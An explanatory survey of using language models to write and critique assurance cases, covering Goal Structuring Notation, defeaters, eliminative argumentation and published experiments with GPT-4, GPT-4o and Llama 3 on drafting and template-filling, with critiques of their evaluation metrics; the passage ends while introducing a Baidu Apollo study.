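# Language models that write assurance arguments and search for their defeaters

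## Assurance cases, Goal Structuring Notation and defeaters

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is fit for a particular use in a particular setting. Assurance cases are named after the property they argue for, such as safety cases, security cases and reliability cases. Companies write them for aircraft, railways, cars, medical devices and nuclear plants, usually because someone who can refuse permission wants a reason to trust the system. Since 2023, researchers have tried using large language models to draft these arguments, review them and look for reasons to doubt them.

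Safety cases entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Before that, assurance mostly meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s turned opinion against the rule-based approach, because a developer could follow every rule without thinking through how the system might hurt someone. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that the risk is acceptable, and the reader presumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly think safety cases make systems safer, but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

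The developer writes the case and reviews it in-house. A certification authority then checks it for major flaws in the reasoning or weaknesses in the evidence, and either accepts it or sends it back (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*). In some industries an independent reviewer assesses the case before the authority does, while in others the regulator handles both the independent review and the certification.

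Size is a large part of what makes assurance cases hard to write and review, and it is the main reason for wanting a machine to help. Yu and colleagues give the example of an air traffic control safety case, which can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, and they say that large cases take several months of manual work. Reviewers usually know the system less well than the authors do, and they spend much of their effort extracting the argument from the prose before they can judge it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), whose working group maintains the notation, calls this "industrial archaeology" in the guidance in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). Whole rounds of review comments can be about presentation.

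### A small argument in GSN

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing the argument in an assurance case so that readers can find it easily. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s and is the most widely used graphical notation for assurance cases.

A goal (a rectangle) is a claim, which must be written as a full statement that could be true or false. A strategy (a parallelogram) describes the reasoning by which lower goals support a higher one. A solution (a circle) refers to an item of evidence and contains no claim. Of the three elements placed to the side, context defines what a claim refers to and its scope, an assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification explains why the author chose a claim or approach.

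Two kinds of arrow join these elements. "Supported by" arrows run from a goal down to its strategy, subgoals or evidence, and "in context of" arrows run sideways to the context, assumptions and justifications. Loops are not allowed, because a goal must not support itself, even indirectly.

Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, used a claim about the battery of a small drone, or sUAS (small uncrewed aircraft system), to test whether a language model can find weaknesses, and the same claim serves well as an illustration. An engineer might support it as follows, with invented figures:

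- Goal: the sUAS has enough charge in its battery to complete the mission.
  - Context: the mission plan, with its route, payload and wind limit.
  - Strategy: compare the charge available at take-off with the charge the mission uses.
    - Subgoal on supply: the battery holds at least 80 watt-hours at take-off.
      - Solution: the battery monitor's pre-flight reading.
    - Subgoal on demand: the mission as planned uses at most 60 watt-hours.
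      - Solution: energy logs from test flights over the route.

The diagram represents the claim that the two subgoals together are enough to establish the top goal, but drawing it doesn't make the claim true. SCSC states that GSN documents an argument somebody has asserted, and that a neat diagram can document a bad argument.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is the other common notation. It has the same hierarchy of claims resting on evidence, but it requires an explicit argument to justify each step up the hierarchy.

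### Attacking the argument

People who set out to prove that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is. Gohar and Lutz give the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as the standard example of this confirmation bias in a safety case. A common remedy is to write down reasons why the argument might fail, which engineers call defeaters.

Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, sorts defeaters by what they attack. The same division appears in the formal theory of argument, for instance in Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*. A rebutting defeater attacks a claim. Suppose someone produces a log showing that the drone used 85 watt-hours on an earlier flight over the same route, within the wind limit. The log contradicts the subgoal that demand is at most 60 watt-hours.

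An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. Gohar and Lutz give the example "Unless the battery monitor is not calibrated/inaccurate." If the monitor is inaccurate, the battery may well hold 80 watt-hours, but the engineer no longer has a good reason to think so.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the step between the evidence and the claims, rather than the evidence or the claims themselves. If the drone misses a waypoint and has to turn back for it, it could come down in a field even though the battery held 80 watt-hours and the mission *as planned* would have used 60. Both subgoals would be true, but the conclusion would be false. In a simpler example from SCSC's guidance, a driver doing 80 mph seems to be breaking the speed limit, until we learn that the car is on a private road.

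The GSN standard uses these labels inconsistently. In one part, "undercutting" means an attack on an inference, as above. In another, it means any challenge that cites evidence directly, and "rebuttal" means any challenge with a supporting argument of its own. According to a footnote, the next version will resolve this conflict. When a paper counts a model's undercutting defeaters, it helps to check which sense the paper uses.

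Confusing defeaters with failure conditions may matter more. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) point out that published defeaters are sometimes just failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which ordinary safety analysis is already meant to find. A model that lists "the battery might fail" as a defeater may be repeating a line from the hazard log rather than criticising the argument. Graydon and Lehman ask whether searching for defeaters adds to safety analysis or replaces it, and at what cost.

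### Eliminative argumentation and the dialectic extension

Some engineers go further and build the whole case out of defeaters. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed this method, now called eliminative argumentation, in *Eliminative Induction*. On this view, confidence in a claim is the absence of doubt, and it grows as engineers eliminate doubts one at a time.

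Goodenough works through an example in which the claim is that a software system is acceptably reliable. One reason to doubt the claim is that the code may contain errors that static analysis (automatic inspection of the code without running it) can detect. The engineers run the analysis and it finds none. But they may have used the tool wrongly or left out part of the code. These possibilities are undermining defeaters, and each needs its own answer. Static analysis also can't detect timing errors or mistakes in the specification, so even a perfect clean result leaves an undercutting defeater on the step from "no detectable errors" to "reliable".

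BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes adding this approach to GSN at a software company. The engineer who prepares the case has to argue that the system is *unsafe*, so confirmation bias leads them to look for evidence of problems.

Eliminating every doubt on the list gives confidence only if the list was good. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) compares the search for defeaters with hazard analysis, because a defeater is to an argument roughly what a hazard is to a system. The report leaves the search itself for another document. People now want to use language models for this search.

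The dialectic extension, added in 2021, gave GSN its own way to record such disputes. It adds a third type of arrow, "challenges", which can run from a goal or a piece of evidence to any element of the diagram or to another arrow. A cross marks whatever the challenge defeats. A challenge can also be challenged, and if the counter-challenge succeeds, the cross is removed from the original target.

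Practice differs on how far a doubt about one element affects the goals above it. SCSC leaves this to expert judgement, because losing one of three supporting goals may only weaken the goal above. In Assurance 2.0, the method Bloomfield and colleagues use, the software treats any element with an open doubt as unsupported and carries that status to the top of the argument, so the case can't close until somebody has dealt with the doubt. The strict rule is safer, but if a model produces fifty doubts in a minute, a person has to deal with all fifty before the case can close again.

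### Answering a defeater, or living with it

Bloomfield and colleagues call an objection a doubt until somebody investigates it. The investigation is a small, separate argument attached to the defeater, which it either sustains or refutes.

In the battery monitor example, the engineer removes the defeater by producing a calibration record for that particular unit, dated shortly before the flight. Simply replying that the monitor is accurate would not work, because denying a denial leads back to the original claim, so an answer has to add something new. That answer may attract a defeater of its own (is the record for the same monitor?), and the process continues until people are satisfied.

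The missed waypoint is different because drones do miss waypoints, so an honest investigation sustains the defeater. The engineers then have the same options Goodenough gives for counterevidence. They can fix the system, here with a bigger battery; restrict the claim, say to missions whose planned use leaves a third of the charge in reserve; or accept the objection and live with lower confidence.

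In Assurance 2.0, engineers may leave a defeater standing as a residual risk only if they mark it as one, justify it, and judge it suitably insignificant. They might do this if a failed component could drain the battery in mid-flight but they judge this too rare to design against. Good records of such decisions seem to be uncommon. For *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found the documentation of defeaters ad hoc and inconsistent. They list sixteen things a record should contain, including who raised the defeater, how severe it is, where the mitigation stops working and what risk remains.

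### Completeness and soundness

Evaluations of generated arguments use the terms "complete" and "sound". An argument is complete if it covers every hazard, condition and premise that its top claim depends on. It is sound if its premises are true and its inferences support the conclusion.

A version of the drone argument could be complete, with subgoals for supply, demand, wind, cold, ageing cells, missed waypoints and component failure. It would still be unsound if the monitor was out of calibration and the battery really held 50 watt-hours.

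Suppose the short version also states an explicit assumption that the drone flies the planned route without diversions, and that the readings are correct. Under that assumption, each premise is true and 80 is more than 60, so the reasoning is sound. The argument is still incomplete because diversions can happen on the actual mission and no part of the argument deals with them.

The distinction between incomplete and unsound arguments isn't perfectly clean. In strict deductive logic, a gap that could make the conclusion false is also a failed inference, so an incomplete argument would count as unsound. The distinction works here because, as SCSC notes, assurance arguments are generally inductive, meaning their premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. It also works because an author can leave a gap in an assumption while every visible step still looks fine. Reviewers who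 check only the visible steps will miss the gap.

Bloomfield and colleagues also distinguish logical validity from soundness, which is useful for judging machine-written arguments. An argument is logically valid if each subclaim of one step is the conclusion of another, down to evidence, assumptions or accepted risks. Software can check that. Soundness depends on whether the claims and the reasons given for each step are any good, which a person has to judge by reading them. The GSN review procedure also checks form before substance. Reviewers first work to understand the argument and check its form, then consider whether the author has said enough, and then criticise the argument, which takes the most knowledge of the domain. After that, they audit whether the cited evidence exists and supports the claims it is cited for. If a model produces well-formed GSN, that shows only that the argument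 passes the check of form, which is the easiest of these checks.

Soundness alone doesn't determine how much confidence an assurance case deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat it as one of four perspectives on confidence, along with probability, dialectical examination and residual risks.

### Recall and kappa

To test whether a model finds good defeaters, researchers need something to compare its output with. Often that is a set of reference defeaters, which human experts wrote for the same argument. Recall is the share of them that the model recovers:

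recall = reference defeaters recovered ÷ all reference defeaters

Gohar and Lutz's battery argument has six claims and twenty reference defeaters. A model that found twelve of the twenty would have a recall of 12/20, or 0.6. Recall doesn't count the spurious defeaters listed alongside those twelve, so a model can raise its recall by listing every doubt it can generate. Recall also leaves out any real weakness that the model found but the experts overlooked, which might be the most valuable thing in the output.

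Somebody also has to decide whether a model's wording matches an expert's. "The sensors may not be properly calibrated" and "unless there are incorrect readings" are close, but are they the same defeater? Researchers usually have two people judge independently and report how well they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two raters who both say "match" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

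κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two engineers judge 100 items, each says "match" 80 times, and they agree on 90. By chance they would both say "match" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the items and both say "no match" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so p_e is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, which is lower than the raw agreement of 0.90. Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement; Gohar and Lutz report 0.81 for their two raters. A high kappa means that the raters applied the same standard, which could still be a poor one.

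### Frontier AI, and the three proposed uses

Safety cases have recently spread to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Buhl and colleagues set out what one would contain, Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, began a research programme on them in 2024. Making cases easier to draft and review would matter here because they have to be redone. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer must write a new case once the model's capabilities outgrow the margin allowed for in the old one. They also name the shortage of people and processes for reviewing cases as a separate obstacle. Feakins and colleagues criticise existing proposals for concentrating on the moment of release, and want the case to run from the start of development to retirement, which would add to the work. They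 also find faults of construction that a competent human or automated reviewer ought to catch. For example, one published CAE argument supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack with evidence, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. AISI points out that when a red team, the people paid to break a system's defences, fails to break them, the failure is evidence of safety only if there is good reason to think the team capable and motivated. The same must hold for a language model that searches a safety case for defeaters and finds none.

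In a 2025 literature survey, Graydon and Lehman of NASA found fourteen works that propose using language models for one or more of three jobs. Seven would have a model write arguments or parts of them. For the drone, the model would start from a description of the aircraft and its mission and produce the goals, the strategy and the links to evidence. Six would have it propose defeaters such as the uncalibrated monitor. Four would have it translate parts of an argument into formal logic. The drone's strategy would become a rule that if supply is at least 80 and demand at most 60, supply exceeds demand. A program can verify that rule mechanically, but someone still has to check with a calibrated monitor that the battery holds 80 watt-hours.

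## Drafting an argument from a system description

The simplest way to have a language model write an assurance argument is to describe the system in a prompt and ask for the whole argument at once. The model gets no project files or template, so it relies entirely on the prompt and what it learned in training. Published tests of this method start with *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues, 2023).

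### From prompt to diagram

Sivakumar and colleagues begin their prompt by giving GPT-4 the role of "professional safety case developer assistant". They then use a few questions and answers to explain what a safety case is, that the output should be in GSN, what the system is and what the case has to show. In one example, the system is software that recognises the road surface from tyre noise, and the case has to show that the software won't wrongly report a dry road.

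Two further parts are optional. One is the GSN rules for which elements may connect to each other and how to word each one, with an example. The other is domain knowledge, meaning extra facts about the system.

The output is usually structured text, because these models produce text and indentation is enough to show the hierarchy. Each element has its own line and a label, such as G1 for a goal or Sn1 for a solution, much like the indented drone argument in the previous section. The GSN standard explains how to turn such text into a diagram, and the researchers drew the diagrams afterwards.

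A program can draw the diagram if the text follows a stricter format. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) to Support Systematic Safety Assessments*, a thesis at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Zambou Zambou (2025) has the model write XML, a format of nested, labelled tags. Every goal, strategy and solution has its own tag, and a goal's tag encloses whatever supports it. A Python program turns each tag into a box and each enclosure into an arrow, then passes the result to Graphviz, which draws the diagram. Nesting gives each element only one parent, so evidence that supports two goals has to appear twice.

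### Quizzing GPT-4 on the notation

Before asking for any drafts, Sivakumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) with nineteen questions they wrote from the published standard. Thirteen covered the rules, such as the shape of each element, and six required a small fragment, such as a goal with two subgoals. The researchers first had to spell out GSN in the prompt, in case the model interpreted it as Game Show Network.

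The researchers ran the quiz four times, and two graduate students marked the answers from 1 (completely accurate) to 5 (inaccurate). The average was 1.44, which they call a grade of A. GPT-4 got one of the questions about shapes partly wrong. It put assumptions in angled brackets and justifications in square brackets, when both should be ovals. This mistake is hard to see in structured text because the shapes aren't drawn until later.

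Graydon and Lehman found four works that used quizzes like this. They object that the answers are in online manuals, so a model can learn them in training. They also object that the quizzes involve reification, or treating an abstraction as if it were the real thing, and they illustrate this with a reference to Magritte, that a picture of an aeroplane is not an aeroplane. Knowing the notation is very different from being able to argue for safety. Somebody could know that evidence goes in a circle and never think to ask whether the drone's battery monitor is calibrated. A bad score on the quiz would be a warning, but a good one is almost no evidence of how good the model's arguments will be.

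### Four drafting experiments

For the drafting experiments, Sivakumar and colleagues took two human-written safety cases from published papers and asked GPT-4 to write its own for the same systems. One system is an X-ray scanner like those at airports. Its human-written case has nine elements and argues that nothing can cause an overdose of radiation, because the software and the timer interlock, a safety cut-out, both work as intended. The evidence is formal verification and test results for the software, and a fault tree analysis and test results for the interlock.

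The other system is the tyre-noise software, which uses machine learning and supplies data to a car's chassis and powertrain controls. Its assurance case has fourteen elements, half of which are evidence. Both systems' cases are very small compared with the 500-page cases that motivate this research.

GPT-4 drafted each case under four conditions: with or without domain knowledge, and with or without the GSN rules and example. Because its answers vary from run to run, it drafted each case four times per condition, for 32 drafts in all. Three raters compared diagrams of the drafts with the human-written cases and scored the drafts from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). They also rated how reasonable the drafts were, counting an element as reasonable if it could have been in the human-written case but wasn't. A program calculated a third measure, cosine similarity, for which higher is better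 and 1 is the maximum.

| What GPT-4 received | Correctness, tyre noise | Correctness, X-ray | Reasonableness, tyre noise | Reasonableness, X-ray | Cosine, tyre noise | Cosine, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.867 |
| Domain knowledge | 2.8 | 3 | 2.75 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.902 |
| GSN rules | 3.25 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.897 | 0.817 |
| Both | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 0.895 | 0.895 |

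On a scale where 3 means moderately correct and 4 means slightly correct, the drafts averaged 3.0 for tyre noise and 3.4 for the scanner. Domain knowledge improved the tyre-noise mark by about 0.7, with or without the rules, but helped with the scanner only when the rules were absent. The rules alone made little difference, which is consistent with the quiz, where GPT-4 already knew most of them. With four drafts per condition, some of these differences may be due to chance.

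The domain knowledge given to GPT-4 also included more of the answer than the term suggests. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) prints the version of the prompt used for the scanner. The prompt lists formal verification and test results for the software, and a fault tree analysis and test results for the timer interlock. These are the same four pieces of evidence as in the human-written case, already sorted under its two subgoals. If the 2023 experiments used the same prompt, GPT-4 had little to do beyond arranging this evidence, yet the scanner drafts averaged 3 to 3.5.

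The cosine scores, which average 0.89 and 0.87, deserve much less weight than Sivakumar and colleagues give them in taking them as a sign that the drafts closely match the human-written cases in meaning. The researchers also suggest that GPT-4's cases are at best "80-90 percent" correct, which is closer to the cosine scores than to the raters' marks. The program uses BERT, an older language model, to turn each text into a list of numbers, and then measures how far the two lists point in the same direction. Two safety cases for the same scanner will share a lot of vocabulary whether or not either argument is sound. The researchers give no baseline, such as the score of a scanner draft against the tyre-noise case. For tyre noise, the cosine score was highest in the condition where the raters' correctness mark was worst.

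The code in Sivakumar's thesis pads short texts with blanks up to 512 tokens (word fragments) and includes the blanks in the average, which probably makes short texts look more alike. It also drops everything after the first 512 tokens, so it probably compares only the opening of the thesis's third case, a much longer one for a system that keeps a car in its lane. For this round, Sivakumar replaced the raters' correctness marks with automatic scores, two of which only compare wording, and again concluded that accuracy was moderate and semantic similarity was high. *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Models for the Generation of Safety Cases* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper on the GPT-4 experiments, followed in June 2024.

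### What a better test would need

Graydon and Lehman call experiments like these replication checks, because they test whether a model can reproduce something a person wrote. The human-written examples were published before the models' training cutoffs, so a model may be repeating text from its training data. The scanner and tyre-noise cases come from papers published in 2016 and 2021. GPT-4's middling marks suggest that it wasn't simply reproducing them from memory, but if a newer model did well on the same two cases, memorisation would be hard to rule out.

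Graydon and Lehman also object that the examples are small academic ones. Real aircraft projects follow standards such as ARP4754B for system development and DO-178C for software, which require a lot that these examples leave out. As of May 2025, they saw no evidence that language models could handle full safety arguments in any domain.

A better test would therefore need a full-sized case, with its real evidence, for a system the model can't have read about. It would also need to score something other than resemblance, because both good and bad arguments can resemble the reference or differ from it. Graydon and Lehman want to know, for instance, whether the argument goes to the right depth, whether anyone notices counterevidence, and whether people look for more evidence when they need it. For the drone, an experimenter could remove the calibration record from the project files, add the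 log of the flight that used 85 watt-hours, and see whether the finished argument addresses either change.

Since an engineer will supervise the model, the test has to cover the two working together. Their results can be compared with those of engineers working alone. Graydon and Lehman also suggest a comparison with engineers who have a set of argument patterns but no model, because if the model mostly contributes familiar patterns, a printed collection might help as much.

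### Splitting up the U-SHIFT vehicle

The DLR study used a real vehicle, but its testing fell far short of that standard. U-SHIFT is a driverless vehicle whose base, the "driveboard", carries interchangeable capsules. Zambou Zambou tested a small model on it, Meta's Llama 3 8B, after fine-tuning the model on about 1,000 synthetic examples. ChatGPT named 1,000 safety-critical systems for these examples, and a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote a description, a safety analysis and a safety case for each one.

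The argument for a whole vehicle could be too long for the model to handle, so Zambou Zambou first split the vehicle into five subsystems by hand. Three were tested: onboarding (the ramp and doors), control, and communication. ChatGPT used a document about the whole vehicle to write a separate description and safety analysis for each subsystem.

This preparation shortened the input and also supplied much of the argument's structure before the fine-tuned model began drafting. The onboarding description lists four parts: ramp control, door operation, obstacle detection and the passenger interface. The draft has four main subgoals, one for each part, under a strategy of arguing part by part. The description also lists hazards and how to mitigate them.

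Nobody supplied an argument that joins the subsystems. The doors must stay locked while the vehicle moves, so the onboarding system depends on the rest of the vehicle for correct information about motion. Three separate cases can each look fine even if none of them has a goal covering that dependency. Zambou Zambou leaves automatic splitting and recombining to future work.

Each of the three drafts was checked for a top goal, context, subsystem goals, hazards with mitigations, and references to safety standards. All three passed the first four checks. On references to standards, one passed partially and two failed, even though the system descriptions named the standards, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

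The marking was lenient. For the communication system, the checks required goals for four subsystems and five hazards, but Zambou Zambou passed a draft with three of each. The checks also test only whether an element is present, not whether it is correct.

### Faults in the drafts

Zambou Zambou prints the drafts, so readers can examine them. A small model wrote them, and a stronger one would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

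Some of the evidence seems to be invented. The onboarding draft lists "Test results showing successful obstacle detection under various conditions" as evidence. The description given to the model reports 95% detection accuracy, which leaves open whether the remaining 5% is acceptable next to a wheelchair ramp, but the draft omits this figure and mentions only successful detection. ChatGPT wrote the description, so the 95% may not be a real measurement either. The same line of evidence appears under two different goals, and a hurried reader could mistake it for two sets of tests.

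The control draft lists design measures as evidence. All eight of its evidence items begin with "Implementation of", as in "Implementation of data processing recovery algorithms", but evidence would be a test report showing that the recovery works. The goal above that item is that data processing failure "is mitigated", and the attached assumption is that the module "is designed to recover from data processing failures", so the draft assumes roughly what it is supposed to prove. GSN forbids loops, but a program that checks the arrows won't find this one because it is in the wording.

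A drafted argument can omit context even when the system description contains it. The onboarding draft has goals about the ramp and doors working "under all expected conditions" but doesn't define those conditions, although the description specified flat, stable surfaces and a range of weather and lighting.

The instructions used to generate the training examples may explain some of this, because a model required to write at length and in detail will pad some of what it writes. Zambou Zambou told the larger model to write at least five levels and 10,000 tokens, to add assumptions and justifications wherever possible, and to produce cases that "don't need further revision by a specialist".

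Other content in the control draft is too generic to be much use. Its hazards include data processing failure and loss of communication with subsystems, which could apply to almost any computer-controlled machine. Fraunhofer IKS's *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification* reports that one-line requests for hazards often give inconsistently structured results that are hard to trace.

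GPT-4 did something similar with the X-ray scanner, adding in one draft a goal that the scanner complies with all relevant standards and citing "Compliance certification documents". Sivakumar and colleagues count this as a valid addition, and a human author might well want it. But the goal would apply equally well to other products, such as lifts or toasters. GPT-4 was also given no domain knowledge in that condition, so it had not been told that any certificates existed.

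GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B are old models now, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of these experiments with a 2026 model. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in the Development of Safety Concepts* (Seldon, 2025) comes fairly close, but it compares model-written hazard analyses, safety goals and safety requirements with the work of experienced engineers, and these are only inputs to a safety argument. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) does generate arguments, though it retrieves material from product documents because drafts that rely on a model's internal knowledge tend to be well formed but unsound or factually wrong.

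## Filling in argument templates

The models in the previous section had to devise both the structure and the content of an argument. Engineers often start with the structure already in place by using a template, a reusable argument with blanks, known in the engineering literature as an assurance case pattern. Templates usually come from earlier cases that somebody considered successful. A language model given a template only has to fill in the blanks, which sounds much easier.

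### What a template fixes and what it leaves open

A template fixes what the argument's top goal claims, how the strategy divides that claim, and what kind of evidence belongs at the bottom. It leaves blank the facts about a particular system, such as its components, hazards and test results. In GSN, curly brackets mark these blanks, and other symbols mark choices about structure. A solid ball means that a branch repeats, a hollow ball means that it is optional, and a solid diamond means that the author must choose between alternative lines of argument.

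*Automatic instantiation of assurance cases from patterns using large language models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2025) uses a security template for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding. The short template below is loosely modelled on it.

- Goal: {system} is acceptably secure.
  - Strategy: argue over each security threat to {system}.
    - Goal, repeated for each threat: {system} is protected against {threat} affecting {components}.
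      - Solution: {verification result}.

With the facts that Odu and colleagues gave their models about ACAS Xu, it becomes:

- Goal: ACAS Xu is acceptably secure.
  - Strategy: argue over each security threat to ACAS Xu.
    - Goal: ACAS Xu is protected against tampering affecting the GPS sensors and the processor.
      - Solution: {verification result}.
    - Goal: ACAS Xu is protected against spoofing affecting the sensors and the processor.
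      - Solution: {verification result}.
    - Goal: ACAS Xu is protected against elevation of privileges affecting the planning system.
      - Solution: {verification result}.

Some blanks are much harder to fill than others. Search-and-replace can fill {system}. Repeating the branch requires a list of threats, and the filled template will be only as complete as that list. The solutions are still blank here because the facts about ACAS Xu include no verification results. A careful author would mark the three goals as undeveloped, which GSN allows, until somebody does the verification, but a careless author or a model told to remove every blank might write "formal verification results" without having any.

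### Templates as predicate rules

Odu and colleagues first turned each template from a diagram into text. They wrote it as a list of predicates, which are statements that are true or false of an element. In simplified form, the template above would begin like this:

```
Goal(G1, "{system} is acceptably secure")
HasPlaceholder(G1)
SupportedBy(G1, S1)
HasMultiplicity(S1, G2, "1 of *")
```

The last line means that strategy S1 has an unspecified number of copies of goal G2 below it. The full version also records each element's depth in the diagram and has predicates for optional branches and choices.

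The researchers reviewed 92 studies of templates and chose five that described both a template and a human-written case made from it. Besides ACAS Xu, the systems are BlueROV2, an underwater robot that follows pipelines; GPCA, a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers; an instant-messaging server; and a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease from scans. The human-written cases are partial and have 23 to 27 elements each. The researchers used the DeepMind template and case as a worked example in the prompts and tested on the other four systems.

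Every prompt with a template also included the predicate rules, which explain the format. The researchers then added or withheld three other things:

- context information, which explains GSN and the steps for filling in a template;
- domain information, meaning facts about the system;
- the worked example.

That makes eight conditions. In a ninth, the models had to write an assurance case for the named system without the template or any of the other material. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo each ran five times per system in every condition, producing 320 cases from templates. They wrote these as indented text, which a tool then converted into diagrams.

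The rules were present whenever the template was, so the experiment can't show whether predicates work better than a plain indented template. The researchers conclude that the rules work best combined with other information, but they never tested that information without the rules.

### Scores, and the missing baseline

Odu and colleagues compared each output with the human-written case on three measures, each with a best score of 1. "Exact match", despite its name, gives partial credit for similar strings of characters. BLEU counts the short runs of words that two texts share. The third measure is again cosine similarity. The table gives GPT-4o's median scores on two of these measures in three of the nine conditions.

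| System | Cosine: no template | Cosine: template and rules | Cosine: plus facts and example | String match: no template | String match: template and rules | String match: plus facts and example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| BlueROV2 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| GPCA pump | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Messaging server | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

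Without a template, both models did badly, partly because they chose different content. GPT-4 Turbo also misused GSN notation. In one case it used "S" for both strategies and solutions, and in another it added an element called "Inference", which doesn't exist in GSN. GPT-4 had made few such mistakes in the GSN quiz.

Facts about the system made the clearest difference to the cosine scores. For the pump, GPT-4o's median rose from 0.27 to 0.76 when the researchers added the facts alone, and adding the worked example as well did not raise it further. The models needed these facts to fill in the pump's hazards, but the researchers took them from the same papers as the human-written cases, so the models were given most of the answer. The ACAS Xu prompt even included an instruction to create one copy of a particular goal for each threat.

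GPT-4o's string-match score for ACAS Xu was higher without facts about the system (0.82) than with them. This is probably because the human-written case and the model's output both keep most of the template's fixed wording, so they would resemble each other even with nothing filled in. The researchers filled in part of the ACAS Xu reference case themselves by replacing "System" with "ACAS Xu". They don't report the blank template's score against the human-written case, which would be a useful baseline.

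A related tool, *SmartGSN* (Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues, 2024), looks for a template in a finished case. It computes the BLEU and cosine similarity between the two, and GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo then reports a match if both scores reach a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, it found a correct template in all five human-written cases, and with 0.8 it found none. The researchers report no runs on cases that lack the template, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

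The ACAS Xu and BlueROV2 templates still matched at a threshold of 0.6, so if the tool applied its rule correctly, these blank templates score at least 0.6 on BLEU against the human-written cases. The versions GPT-4o filled in, when given facts and an example, scored 0.76 and 0.57. These scores are only roughly comparable, because SmartGSN compares both texts in predicate form, which adds shared vocabulary. Even so, a good part of the apparent success on these two systems may come from the template's own wording.

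The choice of worked example also affected the string-match score. In the condition with all the information, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on BlueROV2 when the example was DeepMind and about 0.2 when it was any of the other three systems. The cosine score stayed between 0.86 and 0.89 throughout, so it is difficult to know whether the arguments were worse with the other examples.

### How many branches?

Repeated branches caused the most visible problems. The BlueROV2 template allows an element to repeat in three places but doesn't specify how many times. In the human-written case, one goal appears three times, an assumption three times and another goal once, for 24 elements in total. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one copy of each and produced 18 elements. GPT-4o wrote three copies of each and produced 42, partly because it completed two branches that were left undeveloped in the human-written case.

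Odu and colleagues treat this as an ambiguity in the notation and plan to add rules about the number of copies. Those rules might improve the scores, but the right number depends on the system. If a branch repeats for each hazard, somebody has to know how many hazards there are. A model that writes one copy where three belong has dropped two hazards from the argument, and the finished diagram would not show that they are missing. GPT-4o also finished branches that the human authors skipped, and a similarity score penalises it for this whether or not it finished them well.

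Two of the researchers also rated 40 of the outputs by hand, all from the condition with rules, facts and an example. They used the same reasonableness measure as in the GPT-4 experiments, where 1 is the best mark and 5 the worst. GPT-4o averaged 2.75 and GPT-4 Turbo 3.05, while GPT-4's drafts without templates had averages between 2 and 2.75. These results give no evidence that templates make the content more reasonable, but they don't show that templates make arguments worse either, because the systems were different. Cases with the same cosine score could also get different ratings: GPT-4o scored 0.92 on both ACAS Xu and BlueROV2, but the raters gave it 2.0 on the first and 2.8 on the second.

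The researchers conclude that models can produce first drafts from templates, but that human experts still have to correct the drafts. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo are old models now, and a newer one would probably handle the notation better, but it would still need the list of hazards.

### Baidu Apollo: "Are we there yet?"

Odu, Belle and Wang tried the same method on a larger example in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (2025). Baidu Apollo is an open-source self-driving system, and the researchers chose the component that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. They first wrote the safety case by hand. They did a hazard analysis, produced sixteen supporting artefacts such as system descriptions and safety requirements, and filled in templates from AMLAS, a published method for assuring machine-learning components. Two of them then reviewed the result against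 nine criteria and refined it into a final version with 38 elements.

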